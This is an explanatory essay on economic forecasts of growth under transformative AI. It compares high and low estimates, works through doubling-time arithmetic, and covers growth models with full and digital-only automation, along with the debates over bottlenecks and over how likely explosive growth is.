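# Forecasting economic growth under transformative AI: double-digit rates, thousand-fold GDP, and how much detail can be known

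## What the forecasts claim, and the arithmetic of growth

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economists, AI researchers and the heads of technology companies have published widely differing estimates of how AI will affect economic growth. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) puts the range for the coming decade at 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Governments base budgets and pension rules on an assumed growth rate, so they have to choose a number long before anyone knows which estimate was right.

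Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what kind of work AI takes over. Digital work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer, such as bookkeeping, programming or drafting a contract. Physical work needs a body or a machine to act on the world, as in building, mining, cleaning or nursing. Full automation means that AI and robots can do all digital and physical work as well and as cheaply as people.

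### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Most of the numbers refer to real gross domestic product (real GDP), the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. "Final" means that statisticians count a loaf of bread but not the flour that went into it, which would otherwise be counted twice. Gross world product is the same measure for the whole world.

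Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect US real GDP to grow by 2.0 percent a year in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median respondent to the paper's survey expected annual growth of 2.5 percent by 2030. Forecasts for world growth usually range from about 3 to about 5 percent a year.

Each year's growth enlarges the base for the next, so after t years at an annual growth rate g, an economy's output is (1 + g)^t times what it was. It therefore takes ln M / ln(1 + g) years to reach M times its starting size, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2 percent a year, output doubles in 0.693 / 0.0198, or 35, years. Ten doublings multiply output by 1,024, so people who discuss a thousand-fold rise in GDP often count in doublings.

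| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years | Time to a thousand-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times today's | 349 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 72 years |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 times | 49 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 26 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 times | 10 years |
| 6,300% | 2 months | – | 20 months |

At today's American growth rate, a thousand-fold rise in GDP takes about 350 years. At 30 percent a year, it takes about 26. The last row has no entry for 15 years because the result would be a 28-digit number that corresponds to nothing physical. Growth that fast could only last a short time, and any growth rate means little without a duration. An economy growing at 30 percent a year is 30 percent larger after one year and almost 14 times as large after a decade.

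Writers on AI use the term explosive growth for growth of about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times today's rate, though the threshold varies a little by author. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, describe an acceleration by "about an order of magnitude", comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI by growth in gross world product of 20 to 30 percent a year, according to a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, one participant proposed a stricter definition of at least ten times the annual rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. The same participant gave a 65 percent chance that such growth follows once AI automates the vast majority of the tasks people now perform.

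### The high claims

The mildest of the well-known high claims comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite him in the New York Times in February 2026 as saying that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. They list this among predictions for advanced economies and give no decade for it. That rate falls short of explosive growth, but it would still double output every five to seven years, a pace the fastest-growing East Asian economies reached at their 20th-century peaks.

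Elon Musk has made a similarly large forecast for the United States alone, predicting double-digit growth within 18 months. *World's Richest Person Elon Musk Sees Double-Digit US Growth Within 18 Months* (Sri, 2025) reported it on 24 December 2025, so the deadline falls in mid-2027. Official statistics will soon show whether he was right.

Leopold Aschenbrenner goes much further. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the path to superhuman AI published in June 2024, he wrote that growth could reach "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year" (Aschenbrenner 2024). People usually quote the first half, but the second is a much bigger claim. Two doublings a year is growth of 300 percent, and at that rate GDP would rise a thousand-fold in five years, instead of the 26 it would take at 30 percent. He is writing about the 2030s and names no country, though he sets the claim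 beside a table of doubling times for the global economy. The claim assumes full automation. Aschenbrenner expects AI to take over cognitive work first and thinks robots might add "a few years of delay", since he sees the remaining problem in robotics as mostly one of software. He also allows that regulation could keep lawyers and doctors human and that parents may still prefer human nannies, which would hold down overall GDP growth.

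In a widely shared tweet that Musk endorsed, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised readers to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s". Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year, but the words they quote do not require that. Growth of 7 percent a year doubles the economy once in a decade, 15 percent doubles it twice, and 23 percent doubles it three times. At 100 percent, the economy would double every year and be about a thousand times as large in 2040 as in 2030. A reader could take the tweet as agreeing with Amodei or as predicting growth far above Aschenbrenner's 30 percent.

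The fastest growth forecast comes from a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Shulman is a researcher who has strongly influenced how the leaders of AI companies picture the future. The best-known wording is from the host, Rob Wiblin, who summarises the view as a world economy that doubles in "well under a year" and later as one that doubles every couple of months. Shulman's own phrase is "a one-month doubling time", which he applies to energy supply, based on how quickly solar panels generate as much energy as was used to make them. He does not dispute Wiblin's broader summary, and in a passage on safety he contrasts doubling the economy every year with doubling it every month. His claim covers the whole world, assumes full automation, and is about physical capacity (energy, machines, robots) more than GDP as statisticians measure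 it. He thinks it "more likely than not" that a transition of broadly this kind begins within 20 years, so by about 2044.

### The low forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), collects fourteen estimates published between March 2023 and September 2025. It is useful mainly because it sets out each forecast's assumptions next to its number. The sources include Goldman Sachs, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, the OECD, the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, and the research group Epoch AI. The table gives eight of the fourteen estimates.

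| Forecast | Figure | Region and measure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | adds 1.5 points a year | US labour productivity | ten years after widespread adoption |
| Acemoglu, April 2024 | adds at most 0.07 points a year | US total factor productivity | next ten years |
| OECD, late 2024 | adds 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | US total factor productivity | next decade |
| European Central Bank, March 2025 | adds about 0.3 points a year | euro-area total factor productivity | next ten years |
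| International Monetary Fund, April 2025 | adds 0.2 points a year | European productivity | next five years |
| Penn Wharton, September 2025 | adds 0.15 points a year | US productivity and GDP | to 2035 |
| Korinek and Suh, March 2024 | total growth of about 18% a year | output in a model economy | if full automation comes within 20 years |
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | total growth of about 30% a year | gross world product | by 2035 |

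Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it leaves out gains that come simply from giving workers more machines. Estimates of AI's effect therefore depend on which one is measured. OECD economists put AI's contribution at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for total factor productivity and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 7 percent is for the total effect on global GDP over ten years, or about 0.7 percent a year.

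Ten of the fourteen estimates add 1.5 percentage points or less to annual growth. With a 2 percent baseline, total growth would be roughly 2.1 to 3.5 percent a year, mostly below 3, though the sum is rough because several of the ten concern productivity and some concern Europe. Two more, from 2023 and 2024, add 2.5 to 2.8 points. The remaining two are much higher, at 18 percent (Korinek and Suh) and 30 percent (Epoch AI). Cunningham lists both under "Annual Excess Growth", but his notes on the two papers show that they are total growth rates.

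Korinek's forecast of 18 percent a year is more than 200 times Acemoglu's 0.71 percent per decade. Shenk describes the gap as 25-fold, which comes from dividing 18 by 0.71 without converting both to yearly rates.

The gap is so wide because the forecasters are answering different questions. Acemoglu assumes that firms will profitably hand about 4.6 percent of all tasks to AI within ten years. Goldman Sachs leaves out outdoor and physical jobs and does not consider robots. Cunningham's second piece, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), criticizes most academic forecasts, including Acemoglu's, for in effect assuming that AI will get no better than it already is. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) likewise attributes the split to the fact that most AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can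 do almost any intellectual task a person can, while most economists do not. It adds that the low estimates consider only models of about the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

The low estimates are therefore weak evidence against the high ones. An estimate of how GPT-4 affects office work has little bearing on an economy in which robots build robots. But it is some evidence of how slowly firms adopt new tools, which could matter in either case.

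### Levels before rates

Annual growth rates are hard to judge by feel, so Moll and Imas advise people to first ask how much richer we will be in, say, 15 years, and then work out the growth rate that would get us there. Being twice as rich in 15 years seems like a lot to most people, and it takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Being ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make us a hundred times as rich as today. Moll and Imas bet that most people would arrive at much lower growth rates this way than if asked for a rate directly.

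The economists also point out that growth will not jump from 2 percent to its new rate overnight, and the slower the early years are, the faster later years have to be to reach the same level. Suppose growth stays at 2 percent for the first five of the 15 years. Doubling by the end then requires growth of about 6 percent a year for the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires about 25 percent.

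Cunningham summarises Korinek and Suh's scenario as one in which GDP triples over 15 years, which is an average of 7.6 percent a year. But the figure usually quoted from their paper is 18 percent, the rate that growth reaches as automation becomes complete.

Fifteen years of growth at Amodei's 10 to 15 percent a year would make an economy four to eight times as large, and Aschenbrenner's 30 percent would make it 51 times as large. Moll and Imas regard 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They consider rates above 10 percent extremely unlikely because several conditions would all have to hold at once. They stress that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous.

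The exercise can reveal when people name a growth rate without meaning what it implies. It cannot show that the rate is wrong, because people's sense of how much growth is a lot over 15 years comes from a lifetime of growth at around 2 percent a year, and the two sides dispute whether that experience is still a guide.

### How much anyone has tried to say

Economists and planners call uncertainty deep when people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or how to value the outcomes. Growth under transformative AI fits that description fairly well. O'Neill and colleagues plot five futures for world GDP per person to 2050, each with a growth rate taken from a different study. One has an intelligence explosion, another has modest growth, and a third ends in human extinction. Averaging the five futures would give a number that none of the studies supports.

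The forecasts offer less detail than the confidence of some claims suggests. Cunningham found many forecasts of AI capabilities but far fewer of their effects on wages, employment, land prices or incomes in different countries. As of October 2025 he knew of only two concrete economic forecasts that allow for artificial general intelligence, Korinek and Suh's and Epoch AI's. Of the fourteen forecasts he collected, thirteen are marked "not discussed" for consumer surplus (what goods are worth to buyers beyond the price they pay). Epoch AI's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not predict 30 percent average growth in the United States over the next ten years, even though his model produces rates of that order for the world with some reasonable inputs.

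The claims range from a few hundredths of a percentage point a year to a doubling every month. They also differ in region, measure, decade and how much human work they assume machines will do. Which of them does any evidence support, and in how much detail?

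## Past accelerations, and growth theory when machines can do all work

World output has grown at an increasing rate for most of the past 10,000 years, but income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. People who expect explosive growth tend to extrapolate the longer record, while skeptics tend to extrapolate the shorter one. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts some weight on both, relying more on the recent record for the near future, because its data are better, and more on the long record for later in the century.

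### The historical record

The table shows when growth in gross world product first passed three thresholds, according to the estimates Davidson uses, and how long output takes to double at each rate.

| Growth per year | First exceeded | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 5000 BCE | about 2,300 years |
| 0.3% | 1400 | about 230 years |
| 3% | shortly after 1900 | about 23 years |

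The first tenfold increase in the growth rate took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. A naive extrapolation puts the next one, to 30 percent, within a few decades. Davidson's colleague David Roodman found that a simple curve called a power law fits the estimates back to 10,000 BCE. Extended forward, the curve reaches infinite output in 2047. Output cannot be infinite, so growth must eventually depart from the curve. It may already have done so, as growth has not sped up since the early 20th century.

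The thresholds also give a rough idea of how long the last thousand-fold rise in world output took. Growth of 3 percent a year since 1900 multiplies output by about 40, so the remaining factor of 25 must come from before 1900. Even if growth had been close to 3 percent in the 19th century, the rise would have begun around 1790. If growth had stayed near 0.3 percent from 1400 to 1900, it would have begun before about 830. The last thousand-fold rise therefore took at least 230 years and probably far longer.

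These early figures are unreliable because governments began compiling national accounts only in the 20th century, and economists reconstruct earlier output from rough estimates of population and average income. A growth rate for 5000 BCE is close to a guess. Growth rates in the table rise so much that moderate errors would not remove the acceleration, but such errors could easily change its shape. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge a reasonable debate about how well a gradual acceleration fits the distant past. If growth instead jumped a few times, once with farming and again with industry, then the record shows that jumps can happen, but we can't use it to predict when the next one will come.

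The data since the late 19th century are much better. US GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, which multiplies income by about 20 over 150 years, and the Great Depression is the only major interruption. The trend is less regular in England and Western Europe. However, the economist Thomas Philippon finds that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. In the United States, he finds only one break in that pattern in 130 years, around 1930, after electrification. Samuel Hammond relies on this finding in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He expects AI to raise the yearly amount, after which the growth rate would fall again as the economy got larger.

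Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and China all had periods of double-digit growth while catching up with richer countries. Erdil and Besiroglu cite sustained Chinese growth of about 10 percent a year, with a peak of about 15 percent. These countries could adopt technology that already existed elsewhere. Hammond illustrates the difference with a car whose driver can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. The comparison fits an economy that has to invent everything it adds better than it fits full automation, where much of the growth would come from copying machines that already work, much as catch-up growth comes from copying existing technology. Still, the fastest sustained national growth is only a third of the 30 percent a year that counts as explosive.

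### More people, more ideas

Davidson explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth after it with a theory about ideas. The economist Paul Romer pointed out that ideas, unlike most goods, do not run out with use. Any number of people can use the chain rule in calculus at once without crowding each other the way they would in a building. A larger population comes up with more ideas, and everyone can use each of them. For most of history, the extra output from these ideas fed more people, who then had more ideas. Each round of this loop enlarged the base for the next, so growth accelerated.

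Around 1880, families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they became richer, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. This broke the feedback loop between output and population. Output could still buy more machines and research, but it no longer produced more people. Growth settled at a rate that depended on two opposing trends, the rising number of researchers and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

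Economists call an input accumulable if investing output in it produces more of it. Machines are accumulable, and before the demographic transition people were too, in effect. Full automation would make labour accumulable again, because an investor could buy more AI systems and robots to do the work. This is the main reason to think AI could raise the growth rate when electricity and computers did not. In the Asterisk debate, Tamay Besiroglu argues that those technologies left growth at about 2 percent because they did not replace human labour as a whole, and human populations cannot grow by more than a few percent a year.

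The theory accounts for the acceleration, the levelling-off and the roughly 3 percent ceiling on long-run growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu relate to the fastest rates of population growth. It fits these facts fairly well, but economists knew them when they built the theory, and there is only one world history to test it on. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that accounts in which institutions such as property rights matter more deserve some weight. Hammond adds that migrants from poor countries close at least 40 percent of the wage gap with Americans as soon as they arrive in the United States. The workers haven't changed, so something about the country must make them more productive, and he concludes that adding workers is not what makes a country rich.

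The theory also gives a reason to expect stagnation. If population growth slows this century and AI does not replace researchers, the number of researchers will grow more slowly, and so will income. Davidson concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible.

### Growth when labour is fixed

A standard model writes output as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to capital, and is about one third today. If capital doubles but the number of workers doesn't change, output rises by only 26 percent, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. Once the workers are fully occupied with the machines they have, another machine adds very little.

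Capital grows by the amount that people save and invest, minus what wears out:

growth rate of capital = s × (Y/K) − δ

Here s is the share of output saved and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose people save 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and annual output is one third of the capital stock. Capital then grows by 25/3 − 5, or 3.3 percent a year. This cannot last, because output grows more slowly than capital, so Y/K falls. Once output falls to one fifth of capital, all saving goes into replacing worn-out capital and growth stops. Only more workers or better technology can restart it.

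### Growth when machines do all the work

Under full automation, machines also do what L did. Someone who doubles the machines has doubled every input except land and natural resources. Leaving those aside for the moment, output doubles as well, so Y/K no longer falls as capital accumulates. A technical note from Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, writes output as q × K, where q is the yearly output of one unit of machine capital. The growth rate is then

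g = s × q − δ

With the same numbers as before, growth is again 3.3 percent, but now it continues indefinitely. If yearly output equals the capital stock (q = 1), growth is 25 − 5, or 20 percent. The payback time, 1/q, is how long a machine takes to produce enough value to pay for another like it.

| Output per unit of capital (q) | Payback time | Growth if people save 25% | Growth if people save 50% |
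|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 years | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| 1/2 | 2 years | 7.5% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 year | 20% | 45% |
| 1.4 | 8.6 months | 30% | 65% |
| 4.2 | 2.9 months | 100% | 205% |

Full automation alone therefore does not give explosive growth. Machines must also earn back their cost quickly, or people must save far more than they do in most countries today. With saving at 25 percent, growth reaches 30 percent a year only if a machine pays for its replacement in under nine months. Growth theory cannot determine this payback time, because it depends on engineering and prices.

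Erdil and Besiroglu identify three drivers of explosive growth. One is the rapid multiplication of AI workers, which needs no improvement in technology. In their model, society can invest in AI workers as well as in ordinary capital. They use American figures of $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, with an exponent of 0.7 on labour. Growth then exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the saving rate. That threshold is about $21,000 when people save 25 percent. They estimate the actual cost at about $15,000, based on the hardware prices of the time and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough for growth of 30 percent a year.

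However, the $15,000 is the cost of computing alone, if software is as efficient as the brain. With saving at 25 percent, less than $6,000 per worker would be left for a robot body, so the calculation is much more convincing for digital work than for physical work.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that people who live on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live on capital, so automation might also raise saving by shifting income to owners of capital. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study the risk that automation could undermine its own funding by cutting wages quickly, since workers' savings pay for some of the new machines during the transition. They define breakaway as the point at which saving from machine income can fund further automation without wages. They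 identify the conditions that matter but do not estimate how close any economy is to meeting them.

Land and natural resources put another limit on the formula. Trammell and Korinek, whose 2023 review was published in revised form in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, put the share of natural resources in income below 5 percent. With a fixed 5 percent share, the exponent on machines is 0.95 instead of 1. Growth from investment alone would eventually fade, but technology would have a much larger effect than it has now. Long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by (1 − the exponent on capital). If technology improves by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 1.5 percent at today's exponent of one third and 20 percent at 0.95.

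This result depends on the resource share staying small. If machines cannot easily replace land or minerals, the share rises as machines multiply, and growth slows. Trammell and Korinek expect the slowdown only after a substantial period of acceleration.

### Adding the production of ideas

So far the growth rate has been high or low but has not kept rising. For that, technology has to improve faster as the economy grows. Economists model this with a second equation for the growth of technology:

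growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−φ)

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and it is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. These models are called semi-endogenous because research drives technology, but long-run growth still depends on population growth, which is set outside the model.

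The ratio λ/φ is the percentage by which technology improves in the long run for each 1 percent increase in research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate this ratio at about 0.32 for the US economy and find that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. These findings are consistent with each other. Effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.5 percent a year, and 0.32 times that is about 1.7 percent, close to the actual growth of income per person.

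Now suppose output doubles and people keep investing the same share of it in machines and research. Capital and research effort double as well. If output is A × K^β, doubling capital multiplies output by 2^β, and doubling research eventually multiplies it by 2^(λ/φ). Growth keeps accelerating if the two together more than double output, which requires

β + λ/φ > 1

While production needs human labour, β is about one third, the sum is 0.65, and doubling investment raises output by only 57 percent. The loop dies out unless the population grows. With full automation and no resource limit, β is 1 and the sum is 1.32, so doubling investment multiplies output by 2.5. Economists call this increasing returns. It is another of Erdil and Besiroglu's three drivers, and they point out that any β above 0.68 gives increasing returns. Resource limits of the size Trammell and Korinek describe would not prevent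 acceleration, and neither would ideas becoming harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured.

Taken literally, the equations lead to infinite output at a finite date, which Davidson lists as an objection to such models. A more charitable reading is that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it, though the equations do not show when.

The condition also doesn't determine how fast growth starts. An economy whose machines take three years to pay for themselves meets the condition, but at a saving rate of 25 percent it starts out growing at 3.3 percent a year. If output per unit of capital then improved by 2 percent a year, it would take about 70 years to reach the level that gives 30 percent growth. It would take less time if the improvement sped up, but growth could still look ordinary for decades.

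### Automating research before production

AI may learn to do research before robots can do physical work, in which case technological progress would speed up first. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research has less certain effects than automating production. Unless production is fully automated, automated research has to meet the stricter condition λ/φ > 1, and 0.32 is well below 1. In that case, automating research would raise long-run growth only modestly, from one third to one half of the population growth rate.

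A large temporary burst is still possible. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Nvidia's total computing power has doubled about every ten months. If research on that scale also produced robots able to do physical work, the economy would move to full automation and the acceleration could last.

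The figure of 0.32 may also be wrong for AI research. It is an average for the whole economy, and returns to research vary widely between fields. Trammell and Korinek collect several other estimates of λ/φ:

- About 0.6 for the economy as a whole after correcting for the falling average ability of researchers as more people enter the profession. AI companies could avoid that decline by running many copies of their best system.
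- More than 1 for AI software, where the computation needed for many capabilities has roughly halved each year.
- About 5 for semiconductors, if the industry did not benefit from discoveries made elsewhere.

The last condition is doubtful, since chip makers draw on advances in chemistry, optics and software. If some of their progress comes from other fields, 5 is too high. The software figure has the same weakness.

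*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such links between fields. A discovery in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if together these two feedback loops overcome diminishing returns, even where a single field would fall short. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research tasks elsewhere leads to a singularity (infinite growth in the model) within six years. The paper also finds that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation advances fast enough. That is a demanding condition, and the two sides disagree about whether automation would meet it.

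An earlier essay from the research group Forethought, based on mathematical work by two of the same economists, estimated the chance that each loop in AI development can sustain accelerating progress: about 50 percent for better software alone, about 65 percent for better chip technology, and about 80 percent for producing more chips. These odds are for faster AI progress, and faster GDP growth would take further steps.

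Two papers from autumn 2026 question parts of this argument. The standard equation counts research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers always outperform a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it implausible that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how efficiently AI does them, and running more copies helps only with the second.

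*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how a shortage of people, computing power or data can break the loop in which AI improves AI. It also distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration, where AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, from an intelligence explosion, where capabilities become infinite in finite time. On its own, evidence that AI speeds up AI research supports neither, because most technologies help to produce their successors to some extent.

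### How likely the theorists think it is

Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining driver is a one-time surge in output. If AI takes over a large share of tasks within a short period, output rises to a much higher level, and growth is very fast on the way even if it slows afterwards. A tenfold rise in output over ten years is growth of 26 percent a year, while the same rise over a century is 2.3 percent a year, which few people would find unusual.

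They weigh nine counterarguments against these drivers, including regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, physical limits, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, slow automation, and a preference for goods and services made by people. They take regulation most seriously, though they think it would need lasting worldwide coordination to hold growth down. They criticize the other objections mainly because people seldom quantify them. Someone who argues that energy is limited, for example, needs to show that the limit would stop growth at 5 percent rather than at 50.

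Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are "about even", but they warn against confidence in this figure. Besiroglu gave similar odds in the Asterisk debate, where he put the chance of sufficiently capable AI this century at 80 percent and the chance of explosive growth after that at 65 percent, which multiply to 52 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively puts the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, given sufficiently advanced AI. The economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu's opponent in the debate, put the chance at 10 to 20 percent. All of them accept much the same equations, so their estimates differ mostly because they trust those equations to different degrees and expect automation to spread at different speeds.

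### Why past automation did not speed up growth

Clancy's main evidence is that the American growth rate barely changed during the 20th century, even though machines took over the work of dockers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand. He explains this with a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. The model assumes that inventing new technology requires many different tasks, none of which can be skipped. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, people are freed to help with the rest. If innovation also becomes 1 percent harder each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 percent.

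In this model, growth becomes explosive only if automation gets much faster or reaches every task. Besiroglu largely agrees, so the disagreement is about the pace of automation. He thinks AI will be faster because a single general system can take over many tasks at once, whereas earlier machines each did one thing and required firms to reorganise around them. Investment also increases computing power, but not human ingenuity. He expects only a few decades between having enough computing power to automate 20 percent of tasks and having enough for 90 percent.

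Clancy replied that the computing power used to train AI had already grown 100-million-fold in a decade with no visible effect on economic growth. The number came from Besiroglu, who also said that training computation had doubled every six months, which gives only a million-fold increase over ten years. Either figure supports Clancy's point, but the lack of a visible effect is weaker evidence about full automation, because the AI of 2023 could do only a small part of human work.

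### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow AI down. Most jobs include some physical work, which robots may be slow to master. A machine may have to learn some jobs at the speed of a human apprentice, because the data appear no faster. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress, no matter how clever the researcher is. People may insist on human performers, teachers and judges. Drugs need approval, buildings need planning permission and many professions require a licence. Some work, such as advertising against a rival or fighting over patents, mostly offsets the same work done by competitors.

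Besiroglu answers many of these objections. Companies could test a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and simulations could replace some experiments. The cost of training a given AI model was falling by about 60 percent a year, so within a decade hobbyists could afford to train models that only the largest companies could afford to train in 2023, and enforcing a ban would require unprecedented surveillance. He proposes that a raw material can block growth only if it is vital, has no substitute even with advanced technology, and cannot be supplied in, say, ten times the quantity even with great effort.

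Clancy accepts that no single bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, but argues that many together could. He also points out that sectors without bottlenecks may become a small part of GDP, if AI makes their products extremely cheap and people do not want much more of them. His argument is hard to test because it rests partly on obstacles that nobody has listed yet, but unforeseen delays are common enough in large projects that it deserves some weight. How much weight depends on whether AI would also speed up the removal of obstacles, which Besiroglu expects and Clancy calls speculative.

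### Are the models too fragile?

Hammond's more technical objection is that the simplest model, where output is K^α and technology doesn't improve, produces steady growth only if α is exactly 1. If α is slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, growth accelerates without limit. Economists call this a knife edge and distrust models that have one.

How far the exponent is below 1 matters, though. If it is 0.95 instead of 1 in the earlier example with 20 percent growth, then after capital has grown a thousand-fold, output per unit of capital has fallen by 29 percent and capital is still growing by almost 13 percent a year. Growth eventually fades, but only after the economy has become hundreds of times larger. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that with idea production in the model, any exponent above 0.68 is enough. Hammond disagrees because he expects the 0.32 from Bloom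 and colleagues to fall towards zero as research effort multiplies, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. Nobody has measured returns to research at a hundred times today's effort, so existing data cannot resolve the disagreement.

He also doubts that increasing returns in one business add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may get better at making pizza as it grows, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza do not help much with those. Many newer growth models drop the assumption that a larger economy innovates faster. Trammell and Korinek conclude that in some of these models, automating research would not raise long-run growth. Automating production still would, because building more copies of a machine requires no new ideas.

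Hammond's last main objection is that people have only 24 hours a day in which to consume. If owners spent all their income on building more machines, he expects the result to look like China's empty cities. Trammell and Korinek describe a case that partly answers this, in which machines that build machines can multiply quickly even while consumption still depends on human labour and grows slowly. Because GDP includes investment, it could rise rapidly without people's lives improving at the same rate. But owners need some reason to keep investing, and a model that assumes a fixed saving rate does not provide one.

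Hammond still expects AI to speed up growth, possibly dramatically, but he struggles to imagine growth of 30 percent a year lasting long. Clancy also expects faster growth but does not trust the models to predict more than that. He argues that economists' simplifications do little harm under ordinary conditions, but that one of them is more likely to matter the further a model moves from those conditions. Besiroglu answers that this uncertainty applies in both directions. He ended the debate by saying that a reasonable person could put the chance of explosive growth anywhere between 25 and 75 percent if AI matches human abilities.

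Current data do little to help predict an acceleration. Trammell and Korinek report that tests designed by the economist William Nordhaus, updated to 2025, show no sign of one approaching. Growth is not rising, and capital does not yet replace labour easily. If an acceleration were to build gradually as machines accumulate, these results would suggest that it is not close. But if it came from automated research, economic statistics would give little warning.

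## When AI automates only digital work

In growth theory, the case for explosive growth is strongest under full automation, but there may be a period when AI does all the digital work and people still do the physical work. Language models already write code and draft contracts, while robots that can clean an ordinary suburban house still look years away, according to Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*.

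During that time, digital work could become practically unlimited while output remained limited. If AI designed houses for free, buyers would save the architect's fee, but builders could still put up only as many houses as before. Economists call an input a bottleneck if its scarcity limits output however abundant the other inputs become. How severely physical work would limit the economy depends on how much of today's work is digital and how easily digital work can replace the rest.

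### The ceiling on output

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If digital work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to physical work, firms use σ percent more of it relative to physical work. A common way to build this into a model is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [a × D^ρ + (1 − a) × P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

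Y is output, D is digital work and P is physical work, each measured as a multiple of today's amount, so all three start at 1. The share of spending that goes to digital work today is a.

Now let D grow without limit while P stays at 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so D^ρ shrinks towards zero and the digital term drops out. What remains is a ceiling:

highest possible Y = (1 − a)^(σ/(σ − 1))

If half of spending goes to digital work and σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1. Since 0.5^(−1) is 2, even an infinite amount of digital work only doubles output.

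This calculation leaves the former office workers idle, but many of them would look for physical jobs. If half the workforce did digital work and all of them moved to physical work, the amount of physical work would double, and so would the ceiling. The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of today's output.

| σ | Nobody moves to physical work | Half of office workers move | All office workers move |
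|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | about 1,100 | about 1,700 | about 2,200 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The last two columns are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that a former accountant is as productive on a building site as the people already there, and that there are enough tools and sites for everyone.

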